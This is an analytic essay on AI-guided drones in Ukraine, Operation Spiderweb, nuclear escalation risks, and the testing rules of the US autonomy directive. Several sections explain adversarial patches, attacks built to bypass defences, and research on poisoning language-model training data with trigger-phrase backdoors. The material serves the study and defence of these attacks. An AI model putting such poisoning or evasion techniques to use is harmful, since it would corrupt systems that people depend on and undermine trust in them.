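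CSIS judged in March 2025 that neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army had true autonomy on the battlefield, but camera guidance has spread quickly since then. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built, and wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to an estimate in Breaking Defense (2025). It is unclear whether Ukraine met that target. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use on FPV drones to 2025, and on fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front to the spring of 2026.

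### Who measured the hit rates

The most quoted figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are estimates from interviews with officers, operators and manufacturers, including some manufacturers that sell the guidance. According to Euromaidan Press's 2025 summary of *Forbes* reporting, developers claim around 80%, but a National Guard drone unit commander who had tested the technology reported mixed results.

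Reported success rates for drones without guidance vary widely. Operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time, while those flown by highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* quotes the same 30–50% range from a Ukrainian official in 2024 for manually controlled drones. Jajcay, who kept his own statistics and had no commercial interest in the result, counted hits in 43% of sorties. His rate falls to 20–30% when it includes missions his team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for guided drones.

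Jajcay's numbers allow an estimate of how much guidance could help. Enemy jamming ended 31% of sorties, friendly jamming about 3% and interference from other drones about 3%, so 63% got past the radio problems. Of every 100 drones, 53 hit the target (84% of the 63), but the charge failed to explode on 10 of them, leaving 43 that exploded (81% of the 53). The table shows the product of these three rates, first as they are and then if guidance rescued half, or all, of the flights lost to radio problems.

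| Stage | Jajcay's counts | Guidance rescues half | Guidance rescues all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gets past radio problems | 63% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Then reaches the target | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Then explodes | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Successful hit | 43% | 56% | 68% |

Even if jamming never affected its drones, this team's success rate would be 68%, below the makers' claim. To reach 80%, the team would also need to avoid almost all pilot errors, crashes and dead batteries, because faulty explosive charges alone limit the rate to 81%. But if the makers count any drone that reaches its target as a hit, the comparable rates are 53% without guidance and 84% with it, and their claim looks plausible.

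The improvement from guidance depends even more on how often pilots succeed without it. Pilots who succeed 15% of the time could triple their rate, but a team at 43% could not, because tripling would take it past 100%. CSIS estimates that guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, which fits the weaker pilots. With guidance, Jajcay's team would have gone from an average of 2.3 drones per hit to 1.5.

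The calculation leaves out the quarter of drones that could not take off. It also assumes that the rescued flights would have gone as well as the others, which may be optimistic, since Russian troops put jammers around what they most want to protect.

### Targets that don't match the training pictures

Unlike a tracker that follows a marked patch of the image, software that detects targets or corrects a pilot's rough mark must be able to recognise a tank, which it learns to do from pictures. Ukrainian developers often train small models on small datasets so that the models will run on cheap chips. CSIS found that target recognition performs well in controlled conditions but loses precision in the field.

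Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the camera image. Jajcay's drones could not fly in fog, rain or snow at all, and few of them had night cameras in a winter with 14 hours of darkness a day.

CSIS lists camouflage and decoys such as inflatable tanks among the main things that confuse recognition software, yet elsewhere it says AI can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Both claims may be right at different times, because a network retrained on last month's decoys can learn to reject them and still attack a new kind. An enemy can also create an adversarial example, a pattern designed to make a network misread it. Ukrainian engineers respond by retraining frequently on new combat data. That probably helps, but the model in the field soon differs from the one that was tested.

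Damaged vehicles are a less obvious problem. Most of Jajcay's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, so the drone's camera would often show damaged vehicles. A model trained on pictures of intact ones might fail to recognise a tank that has lost its turret, or lock on to a wreck that is no longer worth attacking. There are no public figures on how often either happens.

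Telling the two armies apart is harder still. Both use Soviet-designed tanks and troop carriers, and both use captured vehicles. A network can learn to tell a tank from a truck, but the same model of tank looks much the same in either army, apart from painted markings that mud can hide. A Patriot battery could at least send an IFF query. The pilot of an FPV drone usually knows which side a vehicle belongs to from its location and other reconnaissance, and a system that picks its own targets would need that information too.

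Most of this is inference from how the software works, supported by interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a targeting model trained in forests could misidentify vehicles in a desert, but their example is hypothetical. Good field evidence would be a record of locks, misses and wrong targets by weather and vehicle type, which the armies may well have.

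### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers with FPV drones launched from inside Russia. It had smuggled in the drones and explosives, and unwitting Russian drivers delivered them close to the airbases in wooden cabins with remotely opened roofs. Ukraine says it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, including seven Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers, as well as two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Russia had 126 such long-range bombers, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*, so the attack destroyed about 9% of them.

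The drones in this attack used ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that can fly a drone between preset waypoints and exchange data with a distant pilot over a mobile phone network. Although many reports called it an AI attack, Janes thinks the operators probably took manual control near the targets. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, reaches the same conclusion from the footage. The drones flew at about 10 metres per second, although their airframes could manage 40, and one landed gently on a wing. Pilots fly this way when the video arrives late. Weaver adds that autonomous drones would have had no reason to take off one after another. The head of the SBU, Vasyl Maliuk, said in an interview quoted by UNN that each pilot had been assigned a specific aircraft.

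The evidence that the drones used AI is an SBU statement that some lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route". This could refer to image recognition, as Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that the SBU had trained software on museum aircraft to find the bombers' weak spots. But it could also refer to little more than the autopilot. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes an ArduPilot fail-safe that holds altitude, speed and direction when the link drops and requires no machine learning.

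Most likely, operators flew the majority of the drones to aircraft that people had chosen, and an unknown number of drones finished the attack automatically. Weaver estimates that the electronics for a fully autonomous version would cost about $200 per drone.

### Why such attacks can be misread

Russia's bombers are entangled, like the American satellites that carry both conventional and nuclear traffic. The bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to destroy them, but a country planning a nuclear first strike on Russia would also want to destroy them.

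The problem is worse with sensors. In May 2024 Ukraine apparently attacked two radars, at Armavir and Orsk, that Russia relies on to detect incoming American nuclear missiles. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* presents satellite evidence of damage at Armavir. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, suggests that Ukraine wanted to stop the Armavir radar from detecting conventional ballistic missiles fired at Crimea. He could find no direct military benefit in attacking the Orsk radar, which is too far away to detect those missiles.

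Acton doesn't believe that Washington ordered the attacks, but he thinks Russian leaders might believe it did. He also argues that everyone should want Russia's warning system to work. If leaders in Moscow fear missing a real attack, they are more likely to launch on a false or misinterpreted warning. *Playing with Fire*, a page by the British disarmament group Salisbury CND, quotes Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine as covering attacks on military infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

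Autonomy would make the motive for an attack harder to determine. A network trained only to recognize a radar's shape cannot identify whether the radar is part of a nuclear warning system. If a drone using that network hit a warning radar by mistake, Ukraine could truthfully say that nobody had chosen the target, but Russia would have no way to check. Ukraine also could not call off a jammed drone after an urgent telephone call. These problems do not apply to most of the Spiderweb drones if their pilots were in control.

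Some analysts think the danger of nuclear escalation is exaggerated. An Atlantic Council (2021) paper argues that the supposed reasons for using nuclear weapons after such attacks are logically inconsistent. Later events give this view some support. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Armavir or Spiderweb, and Ukraine has continued its attacks. In 2026 its long-range drones destroyed another Tu-95MS bomber at Engels airbase, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities*.

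But bombers matter much less to Russia's ability to retaliate than missile silos and submarines do, as Gough (2025) points out in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*. He worries that Ukraine will take the muted response to Spiderweb as a sign that it can safely attack the silos and submarines too. He also notes that Western media repeated Ukraine's early figure of more than 40 aircraft hit before independent analysts cut it by more than half. In a worse crisis, leaders might act on the first number. Russia seems to take the threat to its submarines seriously. Satellite images that RBC-Ukraine published in May 2026 show an anti-drone net covering an entire nuclear submarine.

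## Experiments that deceive image recognition and corrupt training data

Fog, mud or a missing turret can mislead a drone's recognition software, and an enemy can mislead it deliberately with adversarial examples or with data poisoning, which means planting material in the training data. Researchers have demonstrated both methods many times, but almost always under conditions far easier for the attacker than those on a battlefield.

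### Why a small change can flip the answer

A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, a common input size for detection software, has three brightness values per pixel, or about 1.23 million numbers. A neural network combines these numbers into a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* to the image *x* that solves this problem:

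maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with no entry of *δ* larger than *ε*

Here *f* is the network, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) and *ε* is a limit on the change to the image, small enough that a person doesn't notice it. Engineers train the network by adjusting its weights to reduce *L*, while the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to increase it.

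A toy network shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose its score for "tank" is a weighted sum of the 1.23 million values, each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the attacker moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up and the score drops by 12.3. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, the network's confidence in "tank" falls from 99.9% to about 0.5%. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because its effects mostly cancel. A network can therefore handle ordinary camera noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they often behave enough like weighted sums for the attack to work.

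Most early attacks edited the pixels of digital images. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* that such attacks typically assume the attacker can change the image directly and has full access to the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. An enemy on a battlefield usually has neither kind of access.

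### Altered road signs

A pattern on a physical object has to deceive image recognition after printing and from many distances and angles, so researchers optimise it over many simulated views instead of one image. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) found that patches made without this step almost never worked once the camera moved.

Road signs were the classic target of these experiments before 2025. When the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2019), launched a programme on such deception, it cited an altered stop sign that a neural network had classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. That year, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system.

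Attacks were much less successful in later tests on commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried the leading sign-hiding attacks on four car models from best-selling brands, without knowing what networks the cars used. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar recognition models. However, one attack worked every time against one car's recognition of one type of sign.

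Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to memory. The cars commonly kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, so an attacker hiding a sign had to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If a patch hides a sign in 90% of video frames, and frames are independent, the chance of hiding it through 20 frames is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs only one success, so a fake that works in 5% of frames has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true numbers would be less extreme, but the asymmetry would remain.

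The same reasoning should apply to a weapon that searches video for tanks and locks on to the first one it detects. Hiding a real tank from it would be hard, but making it detect a false one would be easier.

### Patches that hide people

Yan and colleagues made patches that hide people from eight detection models. They measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones, and set each model's score on unaltered images at 100%. On one set of pedestrian photographs, patches designed for the model being tested cut its score to between 1% and 28%. Patches designed for a different model still cut it to about 44% or less, so not knowing the model would hinder an attacker only modestly.

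Software had pasted those patches into photographs. In the physical tests, volunteers wore printed patches 24 cm wide at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The researchers treat 1.5 metres as far range. With the same camera, a patch 100 metres away would have to be 16 metres wide, more than the length of a tank, to fill as many pixels as the printed patches did at 1.5 metres.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a somewhat more demanding test, with recordings made at distances from 20 metres down to zero. A detector identified a pedestrian with over 90% confidence when the pedestrian held a blank sheet of paper, but failed completely when the pedestrian had an A4 patch on the chest. The researchers concede that they could not strictly control the weather, lighting or positions.

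Yuan and Zhang measured where a patch stops working. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 pictures of each object. They designed the patches for the same network they tested, which favored the attacker.

| Distance from the object | Within 15° of head-on | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 metre | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
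| 1 to 3 metres | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 metres | 25% | 20% | not reported |

The 67% looks odd beside the 0.2% above it, but with only seven objects, one or two easy ones could account for it. The table is therefore better evidence that success varies enormously than of the effect of any particular angle. The decline beyond three metres agrees with other work. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 types of printed patch for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, and average precision for people recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance rose to nine metres. The patches also worked less well in brighter light. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports the same weakening with distance and calls physical performance erratic. It also found that the detector became worse at finding people at a distance even without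 a patch.

### The view from above

In 2022 Andrew Du and colleagues at the University of Adelaide put printed patches on and around real cars, which made a detector much worse at finding the cars in images taken from above. A camera pointing straight down favours the attacker because it faces the vehicle's roof almost directly.

Image resolution limits where this result applies. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, a pixel covers about 30 cm of ground, so a three-metre patch on a truck fills roughly 10 by 10 pixels, too few for a detailed pattern. A low-flying drone's camera captures far more detail. As an attacking drone approaches, it comes within the range at which the patch works, but its software also has many views in which to detect the truck.

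### Training against attacks and removing patches

In adversarial training, engineers generate attacks during training and teach the network the correct answer for each. The weakness is that they have to guess which attacks the enemy will use. Zheng and colleagues retrained one defence of this kind, Ad-YOLO, on a large collection of patches. After retraining, its average precision in detecting people was between 71% and 79% against types of patch in the collection. Against two types that were not in the collection, it rose from 18% to 22% for one and from 8% to 38% for the other.

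Other defences look for a suspicious region in the image and blank it out before the detector runs. Across 11 detectors, patches reduced average precision to 31%, and the best of these defences, NutNet, raised it to 77%. PAD, which performed almost as well, takes about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a drone flying at 20 metres per second to travel 600 metres. In the physical tests, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them, a serious error in a weapon that is supposed to avoid civilians.

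Zheng and colleagues found that attacks designed with knowledge of the defence substantially bypass existing defences, although PAD resisted them fairly well. Patches that look like ordinary pictures are also harder to detect and remove, but they did much less damage. With no defence, they left average precision above 70%, compared with 34% to 44% for more garish patches.

Using several kinds of sensor should help, because a printed pattern that fools a colour camera usually has little effect on a thermal one. If an enemy fools the colour camera 60% of the time and the thermal camera 10% of the time, and the two fail independently, both fail together 6% of the time. This benefit can be lost if the software that combines them lets a high-confidence result from one camera override the other. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked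 Questions* (2025) describes a test ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser, and a test drone with colour and thermal cameras. The people playing the enemy have to consider all the sensors. A thermal camera is harder to justify on a cheap FPV drone.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Certified robustness replaces this contest with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, the software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and takes the network's most common answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A the probability of the most common answer and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the winner, where

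*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values. In the worst case, a change of size *d* lowers the first probability by *d*/*σ* standard deviations and raises the second by the same amount. *R* is the size at which the two probabilities are equal.

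For *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, the values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so *R* = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The guarantee therefore covers a change of about 0.001 to every value in a 640 by 640 image, roughly a quarter of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Changing every value in a 50 by 50 pixel patch by 0.5 is a change of about 43.

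So this certificate is no use against printed patches, and it does not cover fog, rotation or a new type of vehicle. It also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the network calls a bus a tank in 99% of the noisy copies, the certificate will apply to that wrong answer. The software has to estimate the probabilities by running the network many times, which is slow and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

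Some certified defences are designed for patches, but engineers must assume the number and size of the patches beforehand. With one patch and one common detector, Zheng and colleagues measured average precision of 32% for the detector alone, 69% with the better of two certified defences, and 87% with NutNet, a defence that has no guarantee.

### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can alter the training data usually tries to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. The attacker can wait until the chosen moment to put the trigger in front of the camera. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the testers don't know what trigger to include.

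*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 reliably made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger.

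The same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training text but only 0.00016% of the largest models', which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as training sets grew. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models compensate for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. They found similarly that in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required.

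However, gibberish is a fairly harmless result. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because defenders can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial model.

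A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addressed part of that question. With one of two designs, a backdoor planted at the start of training survived all the later, clean stages in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the harmful output in at most 0.06% of samples. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share used for the largest models in the 2025 experiment. Nobody seems to have shown yet that a few hundred documents can plant a dangerous behaviour that lasts through the training of a very large model.

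These results are far from proving that a network that recognises tanks could be corrupted in the same way. Military image sets are much smaller than the text of the internet, and people can check a larger share of them. But Ukrainian engineers retrain often on new combat footage, and Russia decides what its vehicles look like in that footage. Russia could plant a backdoor this way only if Ukraine's labels also trained the network to make the wrong association, so an insider or a compromised supplier is probably the bigger danger.

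### Whether laboratory attacks matter in war

DARPA has run two programmes on these attacks. The older, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began in 2019 and sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme produced a public test platform, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and APRICOT, a set of photographs of physical patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported a warning from DARPA's Matt Turek that a sticker might lead software to classify a tank as a school bus. By then GARD was winding down, and DARPA had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office.

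GARD's tools made defences easier to compare, but did not show how much the attacks matter outside a laboratory. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, and the risk to battlefield systems is "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that in most demonstrations the researchers had complete control of the data and could inspect the model's internal workings.

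There are good reasons to expect little from adversarial patches in war. Smoke blocks an ordinary camera, and an inflatable tank can deceive people as well as software. Both work without any knowledge of the enemy's model and keep working after the enemy retrains it. A patch's effect also depends on the camera's distance and angle, which soldiers can't control when a drone approaches. On present evidence, paint, nets and smoke look like a better use of money for hiding a vehicle.

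The main counterargument is scale. Copies of a working pattern cost very little to print, and a pattern that fools one drone may fool every drone with the same software. That would be a common-cause failure, like the one that loose classification rules threatened across the Patriot batteries. An army that recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy its network, which would remove the attacker's largest handicap. Attackers can also combine methods, for instance by painting a decoy with a pattern that raises the software's confidence. This seems more promising than trying to hide a tank from the software, because a false target has to succeed only once.

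SABER is meant to settle the matter by experiment, paying teams to attack military ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs it, thinks earlier work focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other weak points, including the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links. The teams can therefore combine physical patterns with hacking and electronic warfare such as jamming.

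BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The plan is four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against ground vehicles, and then a similar round against drones. If the schedule started in February, the ground-vehicle exercises will run until about March 2027 and the drone exercises until the end of that year.

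### Classifiers of missile-warning data

There seem to be no published experiments on deceiving networks that classify missile-warning data, so any conclusion has to come from how the attacks work. An enemy can alter a missile's motor or flight path but can't put a printed patch on its plume, and altering a missile costs far more and allows far less freedom than choosing the colour of every pixel in an image. Hiding a large attack would mean deceiving the software about many missiles, over many readings, from both infrared satellites and radars. Causing a false alarm would take less deception, although requiring both infrared and radar evidence makes that harder too.

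The training data is a more plausible weakness. Real examples of foreign missiles come largely from foreign test launches, so a potential enemy controls part of what the network learns from. It could not stage 250 launches to corrupt the data, and that figure comes from work on language models. But a network trained on a few dozen real launches may be sensitive to each of them, and an intruder could alter the simulation files used to make up for the shortage.

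Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that enemies could corrupt the data sets behind nuclear command software or the data flowing into it, which they expect would cause either unintended escalation or paralysis. In their tabletop exercise, players trusted human advisers more than machine ones. That caution offers some protection against a corrupted classifier, but an enemy could exploit it by making officers suspect that the software has been poisoned, which is easier than poisoning it. Officers may then dismiss a correct warning, or a correct report that nothing is happening.

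## Testing weapons under the US directive on autonomy

Since 2012, the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 has required autonomous weapons to work against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as expected in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. It gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient, and no affordable amount of testing could provide much confidence that a weapon's failure rate is very low.

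### What the directive requires

A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. The definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, coding errors and operators' mistakes, so developers must include enemy interference in their tests. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

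The 2012 version of the directive used "ensure" where the current version uses "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre, in notes published by the think tank CNAS (2023), calls the new wording a softer requirement. It is also more accurate, because testing cannot guarantee how a weapon will perform.

The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not mean that a human must be in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports an official's assurance that a human is always in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous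 weapons.

After the first round of operational tests, any change to the system needs "appropriate" new testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. Under the directive, a new operating state or a change in how the system moves between states may require a test of the whole system. (A Patriot launcher's standby and ready settings are roughly such states.) This provision suits rule-based software, but retraining a neural network can change what it recognises as a tank without adding a state or altering a transition, so only the general requirement for new testing clearly applies.

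### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings and data, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive requires a new review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved, but it doesn't define the term.

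Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. Their targets must be objects, not people.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

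A drone that follows a tank its pilot has marked would qualify for the first exemption. A drone that attacks any tank of a certain model would need the review, because under the directive a model of tank is not a "specific target group" that an operator can select. Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption, even though its record in 2003 is a good reason to review such weapons.

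Weapons exempt from senior review still have to pass the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing requirements.

The review's practical effect is unclear. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to go through it. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers have ever rejected one.

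### The 2026 order to update it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI, rigorous testing, and standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version of the directive by early December, though an unpublished revision is possible. Nathan Wood and Jesse Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026), written 20 days after the deadline, still used the 2023 directive as its main example.

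Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in June how it would limit the risks if a revision of the directive shortened testing. In his letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he argues that an enemy has a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded American weapon into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians, because the ally may then withdraw American access to its bases.

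CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system, not only the drone that delivers the explosive. That would close a gap, since a single error in shared targeting software would affect every weapon that uses it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon has probability *p* of failing in any one trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through *n* trials without failing with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

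(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would then need 4.7 million trials. The table is based on 100 test flights a day, each of which destroys a $500 drone.

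| Flights without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Time needed | Cost of drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 days | $150,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 month | $1.5 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 82 years | $1.5 billion |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 82,000 years | $1.5 trillion |

The tests in the first two rows are practical for cheap drones. An army whose pilots hit the target less than half the time would learn a lot from 300 flights, and might accept a 1% rate of attacks on the wrong vehicle. Air defence is much harder to test. Demonstrating the error rate of one in 48 million that the Patriot batteries in Iraq might have needed would take 144 million trials without an error.

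A classifier can be tested without firing. A battery could classify passing airliners all day with its launchers switched off, and a network of radars could classify three million aircraft fairly soon. But the bound applies only to conditions like those of the test. Airliners have working transponders and fly published routes, so these trials would reveal very little about how the classifier would treat a Tornado whose transponder has failed and which is descending towards the battery.

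The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers fly 3,000 drones in 30 scenarios, with 100 flights in each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of flights by 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 59 independent trials. This raises the bound from 0.1% to about 5%. Repeating a scenario is easier than devising a new one, so test results are likely to be correlated to some degree.

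The bound also does not cover an adaptive enemy, who can look for the one image in a million on which a classifier fails. Testers can hire people to play the enemy, as DARPA's SABER programme does, but if they find no weakness in nine months, there is no standard way to convert that result into a probability.

### Butler and Finelli on software

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in a 1993 paper that quantifying the reliability of life-critical software is infeasible. Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, testing software to that standard would take three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

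They also considered ways around the problem, such as recording how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolating the curve. But the last bugs are those that rarely cause failures, so the curve has no data at the low failure rates that matter.

Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 10,000, and fail independently, they fail together on one in 100 million. If a shared difficulty makes both fail on one input in 100,000, they fail together 1,000 times as often. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence in 1986 by running a million test cases on 27 versions of a program written by students. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers tended to find the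 same inputs difficult. Checking that two versions are independent enough takes as much testing as checking the failure rate directly.

Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional software, but their argument seems to apply at least as well to neural networks. Two networks trained on the same photographs of tanks are likely to have similar gaps.

The argument is about what testing alone can establish. Engineers also have other evidence, such as the simplicity of a design or a proof that the code meets its specification. This evidence can be strong for a short rule-based program, but it is fairly weak for a large network, so people have to rely on the tests.

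### Each retrained model is a new system

Wood and Hamilton point out that retraining a fielded model on current war data is useful, but testing each version can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next one. Small changes in the data or training process can also shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand.

Testers who manage 100 flights a day need a month to complete the 3,000 flights that give a bound of one in 1,000. If the supplier retrains the model every month, that bound will apply to a model that has just been replaced.

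Some of the test evidence for the old model still applies to the new one. The new model can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. Testers can measure disagreement by running both models on recorded video, without new flights or labelled images. But if the models disagree on 2% of images, the bound on the new model's error rate is more than 2%, however well the old one did. A useful update will usually change too many answers for the bound to be very low.

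The directive has two requirements that are in tension: weapons must be retested after changes, and tests must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Wood and Hamilton would put military lawyers and operational advisers inside the companies, so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when the weapon is finished. That should catch design mistakes earlier and save paperwork, but it would not change the number of trials needed for a given bound.

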